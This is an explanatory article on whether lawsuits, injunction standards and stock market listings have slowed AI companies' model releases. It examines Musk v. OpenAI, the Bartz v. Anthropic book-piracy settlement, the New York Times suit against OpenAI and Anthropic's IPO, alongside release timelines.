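# Whether lawsuits, public pressure and stock market listings slow AI companies' deployment

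## Lawsuits, listings and what it means to keep deploying

Rivals, authors, bereaved families and state governments are suing several AI companies in American courts. These companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some of them also sell shares to the public or are preparing to, which increases the number of people with money at stake and a right to sue. It is unclear whether any of this slows the release of their frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

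The question became pressing in 2026, when the lawsuits and the share sales coincided. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, three American companies might list that year at more than $1 trillion each, a valuation no company had ever reached when going public on a US exchange. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed in June, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. At the time, xAI faced suits over sexualised images from its chatbot Grok. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed in November. It had filed its first papers in June, during two copyright suits by music publishers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also filed draft papers in June, and analysts cited in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* thought its copyright exposure was worse than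 Anthropic's.

### Training, testing, deployment and listing

Pressure on an AI company can delay training, testing, deployment or a stock market listing. Training is the computation that produces a model. Testing means the checks that company staff or outsiders run before release. Deployment means making the model, or a product that uses it, available to users. The listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is the company's first sale of shares to the general public.

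A delay to a company's stock market listing is not evidence of a delay to its deployment, or vice versa. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year and gave safety and alignment work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI still kept releasing models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the strength of OpenAI's Astra model among the reasons for Anthropic's disappointing third quarter. In June, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, as Fortune (2026) reported, so deployment stopped for a time while preparations for its listing continued.

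A company can also train and use a model without selling it. Anthropic told investors that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A model that customers cannot buy may therefore still be speeding up work on its successor. Extra testing delays a release only if the product was otherwise ready. Showing that a lawsuit slowed deployment requires evidence of a late release or a changed product, plus some reason to think that the delay or change would not have happened without the suit.

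### How a civil suit runs, and how long it takes

A US civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts, the legal claims and the remedy sought. In federal court, the defendant has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 if the defendant waives formal delivery. Large companies usually respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff has no valid legal claim even if every alleged fact is true. A ruling on the motion commonly takes a few months.

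Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. In a complicated case, this often lasts a year or more. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the ground that there is no real dispute about the important facts. Otherwise the case goes to trial, usually for days or weeks. The court then issues a judgment, which may award damages (money for harm done), impose an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), or both.

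The losing side generally has 30 days to appeal a federal judgment. It can also ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal, and courts can decide urgent requests within days. A company that owes damages can normally delay payment by posting a bond, but an injunction takes effect immediately unless a court stays it.

Most of the wait in a lawsuit comes before trial. In the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median time from filing to a civil trial was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026. It was 38.4 months in the federal court in Manhattan and 66.4 in Washington, D.C. Even the two quickest courts in the country took 16.4 and 17.9 months in 2025, according to Tata (2026), *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*. An appeal then adds a median of 11.5 months in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and 15.9 in the Second, which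 covers New York, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. A typical California case that went through both trial and appeal would take nearly four years.

Of the 355,243 civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462, about 0.4%, ended during a trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. The rest settled, lost on a motion or lapsed. The median time to close a civil case was 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, but I would not use that figure for predictions, because it was 22.5 months a year earlier, when the courts cleared an unusually large number of old cases. Timing differs in state courts, where families and state governments often sue.

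AI models turn over much faster than this. Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's weak quarter names three successive versions of one model line, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A plaintiff who sues over one model will probably reach trial several models later, and a final judgment may concern a product the company has already retired. Only a court order before trial or the company's own decision to change course can slow a particular release.

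### When a judge will order a company to stop

A preliminary injunction applies before trial. The test for one comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), and the plaintiff has to establish four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money cannot later make good.
3. The balance of equities, which compares what each side would suffer, tips in its favour.
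4. The order is in the public interest.

Environmental groups in that case wanted the Navy to restrict its sonar training off southern California because of the danger to whales and dolphins. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm as enough. The justices called this standard too lenient, and added that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh even a likely injury to the animals. The groups claimed that the Navy owed the public an environmental impact statement, and the Court also saw no basis in that claim for halting the sonar while the Navy wrote one. But the Navy had challenged only two of the six restrictions before the Court, and the other four stayed in place.

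A permanent injunction comes after the plaintiff has won. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships between the parties warrants an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A jury had already found that eBay infringed the patent, and the appeals court thought an injunction should follow almost automatically. The Supreme Court disagreed and noted that it had rejected the same approach in copyright cases.

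If a publisher or a family asks a judge to take a popular chatbot off the market, the company can point to its lost revenue and to the customers who have built products and working routines around the model. Those customers are not parties to the suit, but their losses count under the public interest. The plaintiff cannot dismiss the company's forecasts of disruption just because they are speculative. The justices in *Winter* observed that such predictions nearly always are, and faulted the lower courts for discounting the Navy's. The judge must weigh this disruption against the loss of what may be a single plaintiff, which money can repair if it is a matter of licence fees. Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurrence in *eBay* makes an injunction even harder for copyright owners to win. Kennedy wrote that damages may well suffice where the invention is a small component of the product and the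 plaintiff mainly wants bargaining power, and a single book in a training set looks a lot like a small component.

Plaintiffs do have counterarguments. The Court stressed that the Navy's training was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects", since the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years. No AI company can say the same of a frontier model. The Navy also benefited from the deference that judges give to military officers. A death is irreparable, unlike a lost royalty, and a state that sues on behalf of its residents has a better claim to speak for the public than a private plaintiff does. Most importantly, a plaintiff can ask for a narrower order. An order to check users' ages or switch off one feature has little effect on other users, so a court is much more likely to grant it than an order to withdraw the model.

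### Five routes from a lawsuit to a slower release

A court order is the most direct way for a lawsuit to slow deployment, and the easiest to verify, because one can compare its date and text with what the company did next.

The second route is cost. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* reported that authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate sites had won the right to sue as a class, with likely damages above $1 billion and a statutory maximum in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. That was less than 1% of the company's valuation, as the lawyer Tod Cohen pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, and by October 2026 Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Cost slows deployment only if it leads the company to buy less computing power or drop a release.

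A third possibility is that lawsuits force companies to disclose documents. Discovery can bring out internal test results, or messages in which employees objected to a launch, and these may prompt new suits or laws, or embarrass companies into changing their policies. The effect is indirect and hard to trace. Courts let companies keep much of the material confidential, and executives may respond by writing less down.

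Fourth, a suit can frighten off investors or insurers. City AM reports that copyright litigation increasingly shapes how investors judge the risk of AI companies. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged in its listing papers that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company without cover has to bear its own losses, which ought to make it more careful, but it can also decide that it is rich enough to carry on uninsured.

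The last way a lawsuit could slow deployment is through a settlement that changes the product, so the terms matter more than the sum. Cohen called Anthropic's settlement with authors a win for the company because it "isn't required to break the models, just delete the data". Anthropic gave up its pirated files and kept selling the models it had trained.

### How a listing works, and whom it lets sue

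An IPO in the United States has four steps. The company first submits a confidential draft of its registration document, the S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff send back comments. It then publishes the S-1, which includes its accounts and a list of risk factors. At least 15 days later, it can begin the roadshow, a round of presentations to large investors. Finally, the SEC declares the registration effective, and the company and its banks set the price.

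Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft registration statement on 1 June and said that this gave it only the option to go public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The roadshow opened on 10 November with a proposed price of $70 to $78 a share. The pending lawsuits did not keep investors away, and eight days later Anthropic priced the offering at $83, above that range. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, more than fifty times its settlement with authors.

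Much of this money is for deployment, since serving a model to users takes computing power, as training does. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI was more ambivalent about listing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quotes the company's statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

One reason is legal exposure. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The law leaves much of the policing to shareholders. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They can usually sue together in a securities class action, and they need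 not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the purchase price, and cannot exceed the offering price. For the 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, including those sold by existing holders, the theoretical ceiling is about $81 billion. A real award would be far smaller, because the company can subtract any part of the fall that it proves had other causes. Still, the possible bill is much larger than the one in the paper.

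It is less clear that this slows model releases. Section 11 punishes misleading statements, so the obvious precaution is to disclose more. Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, by Nolan's count, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger, and a shareholder's lawyer might one day make a similar complaint in court. The new shareholders have little say because a single special share gives a founder-controlled company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

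## Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI began as a dispute about a charity, but he later asked for a judge to oversee the company's future product releases. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. He gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though the trial judge put the figure above $44 million. He left in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. The next year he sued OpenAI, first in a California state court and later in federal court (Fortune, 2025). He filed the federal complaint on 5 August 2024.

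His main claim was breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a stated charitable purpose for something else. Musk said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's chief executive and president, had taken his donations on the promise of a nonprofit and then built a for-profit business with Microsoft. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff. The complaint now contained 26 claims, some of which alleged violations of competition law that harmed xAI.

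### The judge refuses to block the restructuring

On 29 November 2024, Musk's side asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's plan to become more fully for-profit and against three other things. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests on 4 March 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

Musk's side asked the court to stop OpenAI from pressing investors not to fund its competitors. Its evidence was mainly three newspaper articles, which the judge gave little weight because they were hearsay, and xAI could not produce a statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told some investors they would lose access to confidential information if they took an active stake in a rival. xAI had also raised over $11 billion, which made irreparable harm hard to argue. Another request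 was about two people with Microsoft ties on OpenAI's board, but both had left before Musk complained about them. The last request was for a ban on self-dealing, meaning transactions in which OpenAI's insiders had a financial interest. California law lets only certain people sue over self-dealing, such as a charity's current members and officers, and Musk was no longer a member or officer.

The request to stop the conversion came much closer to succeeding. Musk relied on emails because he had no contract or deed of gift. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman had replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chances of winning this claim a toss-up.

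Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought that if a trust existed, everything else favoured Musk. OpenAI's founding certificates ruled out private gain, and she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does irreparable harm. Another judge might have granted the injunction, because the Ninth Circuit lets a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker one on another. But Gonzalez Rogers held that the other parts all depended on whether there was a trust, and that an even chance of one was not enough. She also said Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets that February undermined his claim of irreparable harm. The law professor Joseph Grundfest, in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that the plan might well have a serious flaw but that she needed more evidence.

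None of the four requests mentioned a model release. The requested ban on self-dealing came closest to affecting deployment, because it would have stopped OpenAI from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Microsoft was a defendant and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, so a broad reading of the order could have made it difficult to run ChatGPT, though a judge would probably have narrowed it.

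Musk did get a faster trial. The judge thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028, and offered to try the charity claim alone in the fall of 2025. In April 2025 she set the trial for March 2026 and put the competition claims on hold, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025).

### OpenAI restructures, and Musk changes his demands

OpenAI disclosed a revised plan in September 2025 and completed it on 28 October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated changes and approved it. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI (2026) told the court that Musk had not tried to block this version. Musk's lawsuit may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the company attributed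 the changes to its talks with the two states.

In January 2026, Musk asked for money for himself, which OpenAI put at more than $100 billion. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan credited to Musk's contributions. Musk was suing in defence of the nonprofit, but it would have had to pay him, a former donor, much of its wealth.

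On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any personal award and listed five orders he would seek if he won (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*).

| What Musk asked for | Effect on structure and leadership | Effect on model releases |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent injunction to honour OpenAI's founding commitments | The judge keeps authority over the nonprofit and its businesses | The judge could penalise a release that broke a commitment |
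| Removal of Altman and Brockman | Altman leaves the nonprofit's board, and both men lose their posts in the for-profit | None directly, though new managers might change the plans |
| Altman and Brockman give up their equity and other personal gains | The charity receives them | None directly |
| Return of all other gains from the for-profit business, including Microsoft's | The charity grows richer and the investors poorer | None directly, but new money for computing gets harder to raise |
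| Reversal of the for-profit conversion | OpenAI becomes a charity again, and investors' stakes are in doubt | None directly, but the damage to fundraising would be greatest |

Press reports differ on how much Musk sought. Fortune (2026) reported up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, while Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported $150 billion, about 18% of the $852 billion valuation reported by the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI would not necessarily have paid that full amount in cash, since Microsoft was to pay part of it and shares could have been transferred instead. When Wazzan testified about the January version of the claim, he expected "some portion of their economic interests" to transfer.

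### Whether a win would have stopped deployment

Only the injunction on founding commitments mentioned releases. Musk wanted the court to keep jurisdiction over "any future product release" that involved those commitments, with the power to punish contempt. OpenAI could still have released a model without asking anyone. To challenge the release, Musk would have had to return to court, and the judge would have had to decide what "safety-first AI development" required of that model. OpenAI objected that no court could administer such an order and that it would displace the two attorneys general.

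The founding commitments also included open research. A court order to honour them might have forced OpenAI to publish more of its technology, making its models available to more people.

Reversing the conversion would not have prevented releases either. OpenAI launched every main model from GPT-3 to GPT-5 before the October 2025 restructuring, when it was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. A win for Musk would most plausibly have slowed OpenAI by making it harder to raise money. He wanted it to operate as a genuine charity, and a charity that cannot offer investors a return would struggle to pay for frontier computing. The slowdown would have taken effect over a year or more, and would have held back the training of new models more than the sale of existing ones.

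Removing Altman and Brockman could have disrupted OpenAI in the short run. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, but ChatGPT stayed online throughout and Altman was back within five days.

Even with a favourable verdict, Musk would also have faced legal obstacles to most of these orders. The judge had already ruled that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and OpenAI argued that this barred him from recovering money for it. OpenAI pointed to a California statute under which only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can seek a charity director's removal. It would also have asked for a stay of anything the judge ordered. A win for Musk would probably have hurt OpenAI's finances but left its products on sale.

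### The trial and the time limit

The trial began on 27 April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had divided it into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. By the end, the jury had two claims to consider, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported a three-year limit, which put the cutoff at August 2021 because Musk filed his complaint in August 2024. OpenAI argued, according to The American Bazaar, that any harm to Musk had happened before 2021. The judge adopted the jury's finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims. "There's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," Fortune quoted her as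 saying, and she added that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

The jurors therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. The remedies phase was due to start on the day of the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026), but the verdict left no remedies to decide.

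### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit and complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. A losing party normally has to wait until the trial court has resolved every claim before appealing, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them. The competition claims were still open in the summer. On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a judge from Alabama to mediate those claims and any others without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's position in these talks is not strong. Swift (2026) pointed out in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that witnesses had spent much of the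 trial describing fierce competition in AI, which makes it harder to prove that OpenAI suppressed competition.

The Ninth Circuit could affirm the judgment, which would all but end the charity claims, or it could find a legal error and send them back for a new trial. The court itself would not remove Altman or undo the restructuring. Appeals courts seldom disturb findings of fact, and the trial judge considers the date by which Musk should have sued a factual question. Musk has a better chance if he argues that she applied the wrong legal rule about when the limitations period starts or pauses.

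The appeals court takes a median of 11.5 months to resolve an appeal, so even one filed right after the verdict would probably last until spring 2027. The first trial came almost 21 months after the complaint, on an accelerated schedule. A second trial would have to cover the merits and then the remedies, so Musk is unlikely to obtain a binding order against OpenAI before 2028.

### OpenAI's releases during the case

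OpenAI's main releases in the first part of the case were as follows.

| Date | Musk v. OpenAI | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal complaint | |
| 12 September 2024 | | o1-preview |
| 29 November 2024 | Musk's side requests the injunction | |
| 5 December 2024 | | o1 |
| 27 February 2025 | | GPT-4.5 |
| 4 March 2025 | The judge refuses the injunction | |
| 16 April 2025 | | o3 and o4-mini |
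| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring | |
| 12 November 2025 | | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI launched o1 six days after Musk's side asked for the injunction, and GPT-4.5 five days before the judge ruled on the request. It continued to release models in 2026, including Astra.

Launch dates alone don't show whether OpenAI had planned to release a product earlier, and it did delay at least one. In April 2025, Altman said that GPT-5 would arrive a few months later than planned, because its parts were harder to combine than expected and OpenAI wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. Companies have reasons not to blame lawsuits in public, but the judge had refused the injunction a month earlier, and nothing in the case then restricted what OpenAI could launch.

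### Suits between competitors

Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI. xAI accused it of stealing trade secrets through Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. Such a claim could in principle affect deployment more directly than a dispute about a charity, because a judge can forbid a company to use stolen information in its products. But Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She had also dismissed an earlier version, and this time she did not let xAI amend its complaint (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In a separate competition case against Apple and OpenAI, Musk's companies resolved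 their claims against Apple in September but continued those against OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026).

Apple filed its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI in July 2026, and the case is at an early stage. In October, OpenAI made almost the same accusation against Apple, saying that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to the company, and asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps countersue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

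Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, did win a preliminary injunction against OpenAI. The order stopped OpenAI from using the word "Cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, but OpenAI could still offer the generator. OpenAI appealed in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Suits like Musk's are arguably a check on OpenAI. Few people have both the money for such a case and a donor's right to bring it. The judge took the charity claim seriously enough to speed up the trial. The case also made private emails public and required OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath, whatever the jury thought of its timing.

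OpenAI sees Musk's lawsuit as a competitor's tactic. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Shortly before the trial, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, asked California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). Musk tried to buy OpenAI's assets while he was asking a court to freeze them, which supports OpenAI's view.

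Musk's motive matters for overall deployment, though it does not make his claim false. An order that slowed only OpenAI would have sent some of its customers to xAI and other rivals, so the public might have had about as much frontier AI as before. An unsuccessful suit also costs a plaintiff like Musk very little. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees after xAI's second dismissal.

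## Copyright suits against AI developers

Copyright owners have a more direct legal route to an AI model than Musk had. US law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, and some plaintiffs argue that a trained model is one. But suits against the largest developers have mostly cost them money, and no court in the cases below has ordered a developer to withdraw a model. Anthropic made the largest payment, $1.5 billion, in a suit by three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson.

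### How Anthropic got its books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). At least five million came from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

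For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, though it kept the pirated files. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, whose team at Anthropic bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

The authors sued that August. They wanted damages and an order against further infringement, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*. Worry about copyright had therefore changed where Anthropic got its books before the authors sued. The change cost many millions of dollars, but there is no sign that it delayed a release. The court counted seven new versions of Claude between its public launch in March 2023 and June 2025.

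### The fair use ruling

Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup applied them separately to three things Anthropic had done with books.

| What Anthropic did | Ruling | Main reason |
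|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train models | Fair use | Training was highly "transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use |
| Scanned print books it had bought | Fair use | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair use | Anthropic could have bought the books, and kept them even when it had no plan to train on them |

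The ruling on training depended partly on the fact that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup wrote that if they had, this would be "a different case". They argued that models trained on their books would produce a flood of competing works, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for Meta in a suit by authors, but he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He thought such a flood could defeat fair use if the plaintiffs had evidence of it.

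Alsup's ruling protected the activity that Anthropic needed for its next models. The pirated library and the damages for it would go to trial, according to LegalReader's *Anthropic Ruling Addresses AI, Copyright, and Digital Piracy* (2025). Anthropic had since bought copies of many of the same books. Alsup said this would not excuse the theft but might affect the damages (Fortune, 2025).

### The class and the possible damages

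The three authors' claims covered nine books, so at the legal maximum of $150,000 per book they could have won $1.35 million. On 17 July 2025, Alsup certified a class, which allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in an eligible book from the two big pirate collections. A book was eligible if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The final list had 482,460 books.

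Copyright law lets owners of registered works claim statutory damages, a sum within a fixed range for each work, without proving what they lost. The range of possible total damages for this class was very wide.

| Award per book | When it would apply | Total for the class |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Anthropic proves that it infringed innocently | $96 million |
| $750 | The minimum for ordinary infringement | $362 million |
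| About $3,109 | The settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | The maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The earlier estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars implied more than a million eligible books. Even $72 billion was unlikely, because the most common award in copyright cases is $750 per work. Courts have also warned that huge statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process. But Anthropic could not rule out a ruinous verdict, and the trial was due to start on 1 December.

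Anthropic asked Alsup for a pause while it appealed, and he refused on 11 August. The company then made an emergency request to the Ninth Circuit. It said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle, according to a Bloomberg story that the law firm Edelson reposted. The two sides agreed on terms on 25 August, 39 days after Alsup certified the class and before the appeals court had ruled on the request.

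### What the settlement required

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Under her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and destroys the pirated files. The copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onward.

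The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model. One author asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to have the AI models deleted, and another wanted a ban on scanning books for training. The judge ruled that both requests went beyond the scope of the settlement.

Anthropic also said that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had written that Anthropic used parts of both collections to train models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, in which case there was little reason to retrain the ones it had released. But Anthropic's statement does not cover Books3, a smaller pirate collection that it had also downloaded and that fell outside the class.

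Some class members objected that $1.5 billion was too little to deter companies as valuable as Anthropic, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). They may well have been right about deterrence, but the judge had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class given the risk of losing at trial. The settlement also does not bind other courts or developers, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

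Anthropic still faces related claims. The owners of 1,802 listed books opted out of the class settlement by the deadline, and about 100 of these authors and publishers have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If courts awarded the legal maximum for all 1,802 books, Anthropic would owe another $270 million. Two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the fees, and a class member has appealed the settlement's terms. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were still scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026.

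The litigation did not visibly delay new Claude models. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, while it was trying to stop the trial, and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, four days after Judge Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement.

### How growth shrinks a fixed penalty

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it agreed to settle, to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. The settlement equaled slightly more than three months' revenue when it was agreed, but only about eight days' revenue a year later. Between those quarters, in May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $47 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide.

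| Period | Revenue per day | Time to take in $1.5 billion | Time to take in $72.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $15 million | 99 days | 13 years |
| May 2026 | $129 million | 12 days | 18 months |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | 8 days | 13 months |

The settlement would have had to be about $18 billion, or nearly $38,000 per book, to cost Anthropic 99 days' revenue again in the third quarter of 2026. By then, the theoretical maximum equaled little more than one year of revenue, down from 13.

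A company that expects to grow this fast has a reason to take legal risks early. Anthropic downloaded LibGen in June 2021, almost two years before it had a public product, and will have paid for it out of the income and investment of the much larger company it has since become. A penalty set as a share of current revenue would grow with the company, but statutory damages depend on the number of works.

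Anthropic could not spend all its revenue on the settlement, but it also raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, about 43 times the settlement amount, so it could pay authors and still run its models.

Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million it owed authors, but certain financing events brought the date forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the listing made this money due within 30 days. The $450 million equalled about two and a half days of Anthropic's revenue.

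The cost and uncertainty of a copyright suit can end a small company's deployment before a court rules. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, shut down in January 2021 because a suit by Thomson Reuters had kept it from raising money. The judge rejected its fair use defence four years later, in February 2025.

### New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It asked for damages, a permanent injunction, and the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contained its work. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the Times also alleged that the product gave users near-verbatim copies of its articles.

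The case has affected how OpenAI handles users' data. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. The duty to save new conversations ended in September 2025. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the trial judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order in January 2026. These orders added storage costs and reduced users' privacy, but OpenAI could keep offering every model.

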